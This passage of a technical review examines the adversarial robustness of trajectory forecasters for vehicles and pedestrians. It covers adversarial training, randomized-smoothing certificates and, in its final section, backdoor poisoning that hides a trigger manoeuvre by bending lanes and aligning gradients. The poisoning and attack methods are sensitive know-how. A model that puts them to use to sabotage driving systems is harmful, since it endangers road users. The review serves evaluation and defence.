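| Training | Clean | PGD, 0.5 m | PGD, 1 m | Zhang's attack, 0.5 m | Zhang's attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 | 2.62 | 3.34 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 | 2.86 | 3.52 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 2.21 |

Under Zhang's attack, the forecaster performed worse with plain adversarial training than with no defence, because the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the gain in resistance. RobustTraj kept most of its advantage. On Social-GAN, a much less accurate forecaster, it reduced the error under Zhang's 1 m attack from 8.08 m to 5.49 m.

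The replies to reviewers add three informal tests:

- In a more realistic version of Zhang's attack, the attacker has to forecast the other cars' motion instead of knowing it. RobustTraj reduced the ADE from 6.20 m to 3.46 m.
- On accident scenarios from STRIVE, a generator based on a learned traffic model, ADE fell from 3.37 m to 2.45 m and the off-road rate from 17% to 11%.
- Under APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, ADE with the 1 m limit fell from 4.97 m to 2.73 m.

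STRIVE is the best evidence that the robustness carries over, because its scenarios are not small changes to recorded histories. The APGD result adds little, because APGD should be at least as strong as PGD but did less damage to the undefended model.

Cao's group connected AgentFormer to a planner that uses model predictive control, and attacked a series of forecasts in ten scenarios. The ordinary model led to a collision in all ten and RobustTraj in none, which they report as a 100% reduction. With so few scenarios, zero crashes is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 26%. They also don't say whether they attacked the defended model afresh in these scenes, or whether the ego vehicle braked more often in normal traffic.

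### Adding labels for what the driver intends

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) inserts an autoencoder between LaneGCN's scene-reading layers and its output, which gives the network something closer to the class labels of image recognition. As in the group's later detector, the latent vector has separate numbers for the headway (the time gap between successive cars) and for whether the driver intends to go straight, left or right.

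Training then proceeds as follows:

1. PGD alters the target car's history by up to 1 m per position and leaves all other cars alone.
2. If the resulting forecast error is below a threshold, training skips the scene.
3. Otherwise, the network trains on the recorded future and, where they are known, on the recorded headway and intention. If the attack has changed the predicted intention, the labels count for more.

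The headway label exists only when there is a car in front, and the intention label only when the manoeuvre is clear. When a label is missing, a second network pushes the latent values towards a typical distribution. Jiao's group keep the recorded future as the correct answer, arguing that the changes are very small. That reasoning is harder to defend for 1 m shifts, which can imply a very different speed.

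The group trained separate models against three attack goals and tested each against all three. The table shows the errors on Argoverse in metres. For the sideways and forward tests, the error is the deviation in that direction only.

| Attack in training | Method | Tested on ADE attack | Tested on sideways attack | Tested on forward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | LaneGCN | 5.17 | 1.58 | 3.59 |
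| ADE | plain | 3.76 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| ADE | with labels | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Sideways | plain | 4.28 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
| Sideways | with labels | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
| Forward | plain | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Forward | with labels | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

The labelled version did at least as well as plain adversarial training in every pairing, but the choice of training attack mattered about as much as the labelling. Plain training on forward attacks protected against the ADE attack better than plain training on the ADE attack itself, and it nearly matched the best result against sideways attacks. Training on sideways attacks transferred worst to other attacks.

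The labels explain only part of the improvement. Jiao and colleagues also trained the autoencoder without them. Models trained on the ADE attack and tested against the forward attack had an error of 2.66 m with plain training, 1.49 m with the unlabelled autoencoder and 1.45 m with the labelled one. Against the ADE attack, the labels accounted for about half of the gain. Compressing the scene into a short latent vector probably filters out some of the attack even without labels.

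Adversarial training made the forecasters less accurate on clean data. Averaged over the three training attacks, clean ADE on Argoverse rose from 1.43 m to 1.67 m with plain adversarial training and to 1.75 m with labels. On Argoverse 2 it rose from 0.79 m to 1.06 m and 1.20 m respectively, so the labelled version's error in normal traffic was about 50% higher than without adversarial training. On Apolloscape both methods raised it by only 5%.

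The unseen attacks in this study use the same search and the same 1 m limit with new goals, so they give little evidence about a different kind of attack. The search limited only displacement, and at Argoverse's 10 Hz sampling rate most of the altered histories were probably impossible to drive. Jiao's group assume an attacker who knows the whole target system, which implies a new attack on each trained model, but they do not describe one.

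Smoothing was also more competitive with adversarial training than the emphasis of Jiao's group suggests. On Argoverse 2, smoothing histories only at inference gave an ADE of 3.51 m under the ADE attack, compared with 3.67 m for plain adversarial training. Smoothing had the lower error on Apolloscape too. Jiao's group do not say whether the attacker took the smoothing into account.

### Training on motion that a car can drive

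In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues used adversarial training without the refinements of RobustTraj. They trained one AgentFormer on histories from Zhang's attack and another on drivable histories from their own attack. The table gives ADE in metres.

| Trained on | No attack | Zhang's attack | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded histories only | 1.83 | 2.34 | 3.39 |
| Zhang's attack | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
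| AdvDO | 2.38 | 2.42 | 2.54 |

The model trained on drivable histories had lower error than the other defended model in every column. Cao's group say that it increased robustness by 54%. This figure seems to be the 0.85 m reduction in error under attack divided by the 1.56 m that the attack had added to the undefended model's error. The error under attack fell by 25%.

However, the two defended models resisted attacks about equally well. AdvDO added 0.12 m to the error of the model trained on Zhang's attack and 0.16 m to the error of the model trained on drivable histories. Training on drivable histories did less harm to general accuracy, but it still raised clean error by 30%, compared with 47% for training on Zhang's attack. Under Zhang's attack, both defended models did worse than the undefended model. Under AdvDO, 13.8% of forecasts from the model trained on Zhang's attack left the road,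 compared with 10.4% from the undefended model.

Cao and colleagues suggest that unrealistic histories explain the difference, which is plausible. A zigzag that no car could drive appears only in the training attack, so the network can reduce its training error by averaging the zigzag away. Averaging doesn't help against a smooth drift, and it makes the network slower to respond to real braking or lane changes. Drivable histories overlap with normal traffic, so what the network learns from them is less likely to hurt its predictions there.

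Two facts count against this explanation. Only about a tenth of the histories from Zhang's attack broke the curvature limit, which is a small share to cause so much harm. The replies to reviewers also report the opposite result for clean accuracy. When the group replaced unrestricted PGD with Zhang's attack in the full RobustTraj method, the clean error fell from 2.14 m to 2.10 m, but the error under unrestricted PGD rose from 3.69 m to 4.75 m. The group think the milder attack trained the model less thoroughly. They report no test of that model on drivable attacks, so its higher error under PGD may be limited to histories that no driver could produce.

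The *AdvDO* appendix does not state whether Cao's group generated new attacks against the defended models. If they reused histories designed for the undefended model, the small increases in error under attack would understate the defended models' vulnerability.

### Current forecasters

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) lists only two adversarial-training methods for forecasters, RobustTraj and one by Jiao's group. Published work on adversarially training Wayformer, QCNet or MTR is hard to find, and RobustTraj's results cover only AgentFormer and Social-GAN.

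The biggest gain in RobustTraj came from removing random sampling during the search for attacks. This gain may not apply to newer forecasters such as ADAPT, which return a fixed set of futures without sampling. LaneGCN doesn't sample either, and plain adversarial training cut its error under attack by 27% without a deterministic attack. For such models, the remaining problem is that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean data.

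### Choices when training

The first decision is how strong the training attack should be. A limit based on what a driver or a tracking error could produce is easier to justify than a round number such as 1 m. The number of search steps matters less. Cao's group found that training with two PGD steps gave about the same robustness as training with more, while a single step did not. Raising the weight of the encoding penalty above 0.1 only reduced clean accuracy.

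The balance between clean and attacked accuracy depends on the share of adversarial data in training. RobustTraj trains on both the clean and the adversarial version of every history. Jiao's group tried mixing recorded and altered scenes, which lowered the clean error of their labelled method on Argoverse from 1.75 m to 1.64 m but raised its error under the ADE attack from 3.51 m to 3.73 m. The trade-off was worse on Argoverse 2, where clean error fell by 0.13 m and error under attack rose by 0.66 m. A developer can set the largest clean error the planner can tolerate, then use as much adversarial data as that limit allows.

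Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. RobustTraj uses two steps plus a pass on the altered history and a pass on the clean one, so it needs about four times as much computation per scene as ordinary training, not counting the extra scenes from augmentation. This was heavy enough that Cao's group used the smaller AgentFormer for their component tests. Running AdvDO's 30 steps for every training history would take about 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Two or three steps might be enough for AdvDO too, but the group tested step counts only for shifts of position.

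Adversarial training adds computation only during training. It changes the forecaster's weights but not its architecture, so the forecaster takes no longer to run and the planner has as much computing time as before.

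## Certified bounds on a forecaster's output

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a forecaster's output stays inside a stated region for every change to the input history up to a stated size. Adversarial training does not provide this guarantee. It makes a forecaster resist the attacks that its developers ran, but a better search may still find a history that misleads it.

An attack gives a lower limit on a forecaster's worst-case error, and a certificate gives an upper limit. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) computes certificates for several pedestrian forecasters, including EqMotion (2023). The supplement to the published version (2025) reports a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on the unprotected EqMotion, with a total change of 0.1 m allowed. The attack raised final displacement error (FDE) from 1.12 m to 1.73 m, so the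 model's worst case is at least 1.73 m. A protected version has a guaranteed worst case of at most 1.87 m. This doesn't settle which version is more robust, because the unprotected model's true worst case could be above or below 1.87 m.

Some verification tools prove bounds on a network's output by tracking every possible value through its layers, but they don't scale to networks as large as modern forecasters. Bahari's group instead used randomized smoothing, which needs only the forecaster's outputs.

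### From noisy forecasts to a guaranteed box

Randomized smoothing builds a new forecaster out of the old one:

1. Write the history as a single list of numbers $X$. Nine past positions give 18 numbers.
2. Make $n$ copies and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Run the original forecaster on each noisy copy.
4. For each coordinate of each future position, take the mean or the median of the $n$ results. Together these form the smoothed forecast.
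5. Use the $n$ results to calculate how far the smoothed forecast could move if someone altered the history.

The last step relies on a property of normal noise. Suppose a noisy copy of $X$ has some property with probability $p$. Now an attacker adds a change $\delta$ whose total size is at most $R$, where the size is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes (the L2 norm). The noise now centres on $X+\delta$, but the old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap, so $p$ can't change much. In the worst case it falls to

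$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If $p = 0.9$ and $R = \sigma/2$, the probability can't fall below 0.78, whatever the attacker does and however the network works inside.

To bound the median, take one forecast coordinate and let the property be "the forecast is at most $y$". Choose $y$ so that this holds with probability $\Phi(R/\sigma)$. After any allowed change the probability is still at least $\Phi(R/\sigma - R/\sigma)$, which is one half, so the new median can't exceed $y$. The same argument works from below. If $q_p(X)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts stay under, and $\tilde{f}$ is the smoothed forecast, then

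$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; \tilde{f}(X+\delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

With $R = 0.1$ m and $\sigma = 0.2$ m, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy forecasts. They are the 11th and 89th percentiles at $\sigma = 0.08$ m, and the 40th and 60th at $\sigma = 0.4$ m. Each future position has one interval per axis, and together these intervals form a box.

More noise narrows the range of percentiles but also spreads the forecasts. The two effects cancel exactly for a simple rule that repeats the last step of a walk for 4.8 seconds at 2.5 Hz, computing $13x^0 - 12x^{-1}$ from the last two positions. Its interval is 1.77 m to either side at any noise level. A box shrinks with more noise only if the forecaster reacts less than proportionally to large disturbances, so part of the apparent gain in robustness comes from the forecaster relying less on the history.

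The mean needs an extra assumption, because a single forecast could be arbitrarily far away and drag the mean with it. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest values that the coordinate can take. The bound treats the mean's relative place in this range as if it were the probability $p$:

$$\tilde{f}(X+\delta) \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{f}(X)-l}{u-l}\right) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

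and the lower limit has a minus sign before $R/\sigma$. Forecast positions have no natural limits, so Bahari's group record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the training set and clip every forecast to that range.

The bound on the mean is loose because it does not depend on how closely the noisy forecasts agree. If a coordinate can lie between −10 and 10 m, $R/\sigma$ is 0.5, and all 100 noisy forecasts are exactly 2 m, the bound still runs from −1.95 m to 5.49 m, whereas both limits for the median are 2 m. The median also gave much smaller boxes in the experiments. Bahari and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which affect the mean more than the median.

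### What the guarantee costs on pedestrian data

Bahari's group tested their method on Trajnet++, a benchmark that combines ETH/UCY with another set of crowd recordings. The forecasters receive 9 past positions and predict the next 12. The group used 100 noisy copies per forecast, $R = 0.1$ m and noise between 0.08 and 0.4 m. The table gives results with the median. Certified FDE is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the box. The certified collision rate is the share of scenes with at least one neighbour inside the certified bounds.

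| Forecaster | FDE, original (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Certified FDE (m) | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force (hand-written rules) | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly, but the certified boxes are large. In about half of the scenes, a neighbour's real position is inside the box, so a robot that avoided the whole box would often find no way through a crowd. EqMotion is the most accurate model, and D-Pool has the lowest certified error, by only 7 cm.

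A denoiser, a small network that cleans each noisy copy before the forecaster uses it, reduces the harm from the noise. Bahari's group trained theirs by diffusion, adding noise to recorded walks in many small steps and training the network to undo it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the forecaster together count as one forecaster. The next table compares the sizes of EqMotion's boxes at equal accuracy. Size is half the box's diagonal at the final step.

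| FDE of smoothed EqMotion (m) | Box size without denoiser (m) | Box size with denoiser (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The smallest box therefore comes with an FDE 25% above the original model's. It is also unclear which denoiser produced these numbers. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, a classical statistical method, and reported exactly the same box sizes. The two denoisers perform similarly (the diffusion network reduces noise of 0.40 m to 0.24 m, and the filter to 0.26 m), but results identical to the centimetre would still be surprising.

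Adding noise to every pedestrian in the scene instead of one increased the box size from 0.99 to 1.21 m at the same accuracy. A version of EqMotion that returns 20 futures had smaller boxes (0.64 m) and a certified FDE of 1.38 m. That FDE is for the best of the 20 boxes, chosen using the true future. A planner doesn't have the true future, so it would have to consider all 20.

The theorem's guarantee applies to the true percentiles, but the method estimates them from 100 draws. The first version's code uses the percentiles of those draws as the limits, so at $\sigma = 0.2$ m the upper limit is roughly the 69th smallest value. To be 99% sure of covering the true percentile, the code would need to use about the 80th, which gives a wider box. The smoothed forecast is also the median of 100 random draws, so it varies a little from run to run.

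The box also limits only how far the forecast can move, not where the pedestrian will go. If the forecast from the original history is wrong, the box surrounds that wrong forecast.

Running 100 forecasts in parallel on a graphics card took 0.10 s, compared with 0.07 s for one. That is tolerable for a slow robot but takes up all the time between plans for a vehicle that replans ten times a second. In a simulated crowd, random noise of 0.2 m raised a navigating robot's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and adding the denoiser brought it down to 15.1%. This test used no certified boxes and no attacker.

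### Certifying that a forecast is close enough

*TrajRS*, published in June 2026, certifies a yes-or-no statement instead of a box. The statement is that the forecast lies within a distance $s$ of the true future, measured by ADE. There are two versions:

- In the guarantee for the best forecast, a noisy copy counts as safe if the closest of its 20 futures is within $s$.
- In the guarantee for all forecasts, a noisy copy counts as safe only if practically every future that the model might draw is within $s$. The TrajRS group draw 1,000 futures per copy and require, with high confidence, that at least 99% of them qualify.

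Let $p$ be a lower limit, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy is safe. The theorem guarantees that most noisy copies remain safe under any change of total size up to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This follows from the property of normal noise above, because the probability can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma)$, which equals one half at exactly this $R$.

For example, with $\sigma = 0.2$ m and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.2 \times 1.28 = 0.256$ m. This limit applies to the whole history, so an attacker within it could shift each of eight past positions by $0.256/\sqrt{8}$, or about 9 cm, or shift only the newest position by the full 0.256 m.

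The budget also covers the neighbours. For a target and three neighbours, spreading it evenly over all 32 positions leaves 4.5 cm for each. The group's definition of robustness gives every person a separate radius, but the theorem limits the total for the scene. If all four people's positions are shifted at once, a total of 0.256 m guarantees only 0.128 m per person.

Unlike the method of Bahari et al., TrajRS corrects for the limited number of draws by using a statistical lower bound on $p$. This limits the radius to about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 draws, even if the forecaster is safe on every one.

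The group smoothed four forecasters and tested them on 500 samples from each dataset, with $s = 2$ m on ETH/UCY. The certified safety rate is the share of samples with a close enough forecast and a radius of at least $r$. It declines slowly as $r$ grows, then drops sharply at the ceiling. Below the ceiling, it stays above the share of the original models' forecasts that remained safe under PGD. This comparison is stronger than Bahari's, because an attack can only overestimate the original models' robustness and a certificate can only underestimate that of the smoothed models.

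However, 2 m is a generous threshold. Someone who walks at 0.75 m/s covers 3.6 m in 4.8 seconds, but a forecast that this person will stand still has an ADE of 1.95 m and would count as safe.

The next table gives the best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY in metres.

| Noise $\sigma$ (m) | AgentFormer | MemoNet | MID | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
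| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Surprisingly, Trajectron++ improves slightly as the noise grows to 1 m. Noise of that size at 2.5 Hz gives the last observed velocity an error of about 3.5 m/s along each axis, more than walking speed, leaving little useful information in the history. The TrajRS paper attributes the improvement to its clustering step, which sorts all the noisy forecasts into 20 groups and returns the most central forecast of each, removing stray predictions. The improvement may instead arise because 20 well-separated forecasts cover more ground, so one of them is more likely to land near the truth. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, smoothing made both tested models less accurate at every noise level.

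For the guarantee about all forecasts, the group reports results for individual trajectories. On one from ETH/UCY with $\sigma = 0.3$ m, Trajectron++ and MID both had a certified radius of 0.73 m at every threshold from 2 to 5 m. This is about the maximum possible with 1,000 draws, so it doesn't show which model is more robust. AgentFormer had no certificate at a threshold of 2 m, a radius of 0.25 m at 3 m, and 0.70 m at 5 m. Models designed to return widely different futures will do badly on this guarantee because some of those futures are far from what the person did.

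Both guarantees need the true future, so a tester can compute them on recordings but a vehicle can't on the road. They also cover the vote among the noisy copies, not the path that the smoothed forecaster returns. That path was checked against the truth only for the original history.

### Checking the original forecaster by sampling

Smoothing certifies a new forecaster and leaves the old one unexamined. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, test the unchanged forecaster and accept a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Their method has four steps:

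1. Let every coordinate of every person's history move by up to 3 cm either way, and draw thousands of random histories from this region.
2. Run the forecaster on each and record its error.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the error from the history, with the smallest margin that covers all the samples.
4. Find the formula's highest value in the region and add the margin. If the sum is below the permitted error, the answer is yes. Otherwise, run the forecaster on the most suspicious histories. If one of them exceeds the limit the answer is no, and if none does it is unknown.

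For an error rate $\epsilon$ and a significance level $\eta$, the number of samples $K$ must satisfy

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 2H(N+1) + 1\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of past positions and $N$ the number of neighbours. With both $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ at 0.01, eight positions and three neighbours, this comes to about 13,900. A yes then means, with 99% confidence, that the error stays below the limit for at least 99% of random histories in the region.

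An attacker doesn't choose at random, though, and may be able to find the remaining 1%. The TrajPAC paper acknowledges that counterexamples can exist there. In its experiments, PGD found none in the cases that TrajPAC judged robust. PGD also missed several counterexamples that TrajPAC had found, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

The group define label robustness, which limits the forecast's distance from the true future, here to 1 m, and pure robustness, which limits its distance from the forecast on the unaltered history, here to 0.5 m. On 15 pedestrian trajectories, AgentFormer failed the label robustness test 13 times and MemoNet twice, although their errors on unaltered histories were almost equal. The linear formula also shows that recent positions usually had the largest influence, in line with Lou's results on parked cars.

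Trajectron++ makes about 52 forecasts a second, so its 42,000 samples take around 13 minutes per scene. MID, which generates forecasts by diffusion, needs about 20 hours for 10,000 samples. Bahari and colleagues object to the number of samples and point out that the guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples came from. They also object that the result is only probabilistic, but this applies to some degree to their own boxes, which come from 100 draws.

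### Smoothing as a practical defence

In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing without computing any certificate. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied smoothing to trajectory prediction, although Bahari's paper had done so two years earlier. Their study does seem to be the first to test it on vehicles and with drivable attacks.

They average 20 forecasts from noisy histories and compare two kinds of noise. One shifts the past positions. The other changes the acceleration and steering that produce them, as the group's own attack does, so the noisy histories remain roughly drivable. At 10 Hz, position noise of 0.25 m implies random accelerations of about 60 m/s² per axis, while the matching control noise is about 1 m/s².

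The table shows Trajectron++ on the roundabouts of rounD, with ADE in metres.

| Noise on | Smoothing in | $\sigma$ (m) | Clean | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| positions | use only | 0.25 | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| controls | use only | 0.25 | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| controls | use only | 1.0 | 0.793 | 10.604 | 10.088 |
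| positions | training and use | 0.25 | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.724 |
| controls | training and use | 0.25 | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |

The best setting cut the error under the smaller attack by 90% but tripled the clean error, and one setting doubled the error under attack. The abstract's claim that smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings" doesn't fit these results. Schumann's group name this combination of model and dataset as an exception in the discussion, but in the conclusion they again describe the loss as at most marginal.

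The other three combinations support the claim better. For ADAPT on rounD, control noise of 0.25 m, applied in use only, lowered the clean error from 0.537 to 0.494 m and the error under the 1 m attack from 0.747 to 0.569 m. For ADAPT on L-GAP, the clean error stayed the same and the error under the largest attack halved. Trajectron++ on L-GAP also kept its clean error, but the best setting reduced the attacked errors by only 1% to 4%. A developer would need separate validation data to choose among so many settings.

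Averaging may explain some of the lost accuracy. If half the noisy forecasts have a car leaving the roundabout and half have it staying on, their average runs over the kerb between the two. TrajRS avoids such paths by returning an actual forecast from each cluster.

A more serious doubt is whether the attacks were aimed at the smoothed forecaster. Schumann and colleagues don't state whether they ran the search again after adding the defence, and some of their results suggest that the histories were not the worst ones for it. For Trajectron++ trained and used with control noise of 1 m, the error fell from 0.916 m on clean data to 0.892 m under the 0.25 m attack. For ADAPT on L-GAP with control noise of 0.25 m, the error fell from 1.558 m to 1.428 m when the limit on position changes rose from 0.5 m to 1 m. A perfect search would find an error at least as large under the wider limit, because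 every smaller change is still allowed. Either the group reused histories designed for the unsmoothed model, or random noise in the gradients made a new search less effective. Either way, an attacker who knows about the smoothing could probably cause larger errors than the table reports.

### What a certified radius leaves out

A certified radius of 0.256 m limits the Euclidean norm of the change over all observed positions, so it is less generous than it sounds next to the few centimetres that mislead a pedestrian forecaster. Smooth changes add up quickly. Suppose a person walks 5 cm/s faster than in the recording. At 2.5 Hz the two walks are 2 cm apart at the second position and 14 cm apart at the eighth, which gives a norm of 0.24 m. This barely noticeable difference uses up nearly the whole radius and is more than twice the 0.1 m in Bahari's experiments. The average attack on D-Pool by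 Saadatnejad's group, about 4 cm per position, has a norm of at least 0.12 m over nine positions.

Cars can leave the certified radius even faster. A car that drifts sideways with a gentle acceleration of 0.5 m/s² is 1 m off its path after two seconds, and the ℓ2 norm of the change over positions sampled at 2 Hz is 1.2 m. The guarantee therefore omits easy manoeuvres like this one, but it covers many motions that no car can make. For example, moving one position by 0.256 m at 10 Hz implies an acceleration of 51 m/s².

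A certificate on the controls would fit drivable attacks better, and the theorem allows one because it applies to whichever numbers receive the noise. The radius would still be small. With the noise that Schumann's group used on L-GAP for $\sigma = 0.25$ m and $p = 0.9$, it would be about 1.3 m/s², again as a total over the 12 steps. A driver who accelerates by an extra 0.5 m/s² throughout exceeds this, reaching 1.7 m/s² by the same measure. Schumann and colleagues leave open whether certified regions for vehicles would be tight enough to be useful.

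Enlarging the radius isn't a solution, because the forecaster would then have to ignore the start of real lane changes, as in adversarial training with large shifts.

A certified radius in metres also can't describe a tracker losing a pedestrian or reporting one who isn't there, because these errors remove or add a whole list of positions. They matter because deleting irrelevant road users sometimes changed the forecast error by several metres in tests by Roelofs's group. The certificates don't cover a false map, because the noise is added only to the tracks. They could in principle cover a box shifted by a lidar attack, but such shifts can reach 1 m, far beyond the 0.1 m radius.

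## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that ordinary training left in a finished forecaster. A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker plants by altering training examples. The forecaster behaves normally unless its input contains a particular motion, the trigger, which makes it produce a forecast the attacker chose in advance.

Backdoors come from image recognition. In an early attack called BadNets, the attacker stamps a tiny pattern in the corner of some training images and changes their labels, as *BadHMP* (2024), a paper on backdoors in models that predict body movement, explains. The trained network then assigns the attacker's label to any image with that pattern. For a forecaster, the steps are similar:

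1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a car that brakes hard behind the target agent, and a response, such as a forecast that the target will turn right.
2. In some of the training scenes, the attacker adds the trigger and replaces the target's recorded future with the response.
3. The developer trains the forecaster as usual. Nothing else in those scenes explains the altered futures, so the network lowers its error by linking them to the trigger.
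4. On the road, the attacker drives the trigger near the ego vehicle.

An adversarial history usually has to follow a computed path closely, but a trigger can be a crude manoeuvre because the attacker chooses what the forecaster learns to react to.

### Measuring success when the output is a path

Researchers judge a backdoor in an image classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images that the poisoned model labels correctly, and its attack success rate, the share of images containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. Neither measure works for a trajectory predictor, because a predicted path is never exactly right or wrong.

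Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, replaced them with comparisons against a model trained on unaltered data. Let $e_b$ be the error of the backdoored model on a scene and $e_c$ the error of the clean model on the same scene, measured as ADE or FDE. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
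\mathrm{tCA} &= \text{share of scenes without the trigger where } e_b - e_c < 0.5\ \text{m}\\
\mathrm{tASR} &= \text{share of scenes with the trigger where } e_b - e_c > 1\ \text{m}
\end{aligned}
$$

The "t" stands for trajectory. The 1 m threshold is based on the same lane and car widths as the limit Zhang's group set on position changes.

Subtracting the clean model's error matters because this group's triggers come from an adversarial search, so they probably mislead a clean model too. If a trigger causes an error of 2.2 m in the clean model and 3.0 m in the backdoored one, the poisoning added only 0.8 m and the attack does not count as a success.

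However, tASR counts any added error, even error that moves the forecast away from the path the attacker wanted. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, instead measured the distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's chosen path, which shows directly whether the model learned the response. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), on backdoors in general time-series forecasting, also requires the forecast to match the attacker's pattern at the chosen steps and stay accurate at all others.

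Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also do not report a tCA for a second clean model, so it is hard to say how far a score of 91% is from normal variation. Two clean models trained from different random starting weights would probably differ by more than 0.5 m in some scenes.

Scoring the best of several forecasts makes a backdoor harder to detect. Messaoud's group found that, for a model never exposed to the trigger, the closest of five predicted futures was already within 3.3 m of the attacker's braking path on average, compared with about 8.4 m for a single forecast. A best-of-five score on clean data would also not detect a backdoor that changed only the other four futures. An April 2024 revision of *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) proposes miss rate as the measure of success, because a rise in ADE does not define when an attack has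 worked.

### Bending the road to disguise a false future

A car that swerves out of its lane for no reason would stand out in the training data. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues hide the swerve by bending the road to fit it:

1. They take the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle and search for an adversarial history, using a substitute model and a bicycle model that keeps the motion drivable. This history is the trigger. They pair it with a malicious future, such as a turn towards the ego vehicle.
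2. They bend the lanes in the training scene, with the method that Bahari's group used to test forecasters on unfamiliar roads, until the malicious future stays on the road and follows the lane direction.
3. They adjust the bend so that training on the scene pushes the network's weights in the direction that the attacker wants.

The last step uses gradient alignment. The attacker computes the gradient $g_{\text{train}}$ that the developer's training would follow on the bent scenes, and the gradient $g_{\text{att}}$ that would teach the network to answer the trigger with the malicious future. The search changes the lanes to minimise

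$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{att}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{att}}\rVert}$$

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Ordinary training on the bent scenes then installs the backdoor as a side effect. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues write that the trigger itself is not directly observable in the training data, so a developer who searched the histories for odd motion would find nothing.

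The reported bend shifts the road sideways by $5.75\,(1-\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.015\,s))$ metres at distance $s$, reaching 11.5 m over a 33 m stretch. Its tightest radius is about 20 m, so a car could drive it at up to about 42 km/h under the friction limit that Bahari's group used.

The attacker altered 5% of the training scenes, about 10,300 of the 206,000 in Argoverse, and never used the victim model's architecture for the substitute model. The table gives the ADE in metres for the substitute model with the highest tASR.

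| Victim | Dataset | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | nuScenes | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89% | 77% |
| PGP | nuScenes | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91% | 74% |
| HiVT | Argoverse | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95% | 91% |
| TNT | Argoverse | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92% | 91% |
| mmTransformer | Argoverse | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82% | 80% |
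| LaneGCN | Argoverse | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86% | 89% |

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' description of the attack as unnoticeable fits only some of these models. Without the trigger, HiVT's error rose by 14%, LaneGCN's rose by 58%, and mmTransformer's more than doubled. A team that knew the published results for Argoverse would notice the larger increases. The tCA score understates the damage because it counts scenes, so a scene where the prediction is 5 m worse counts the same as one where it is 0.6 m worse.

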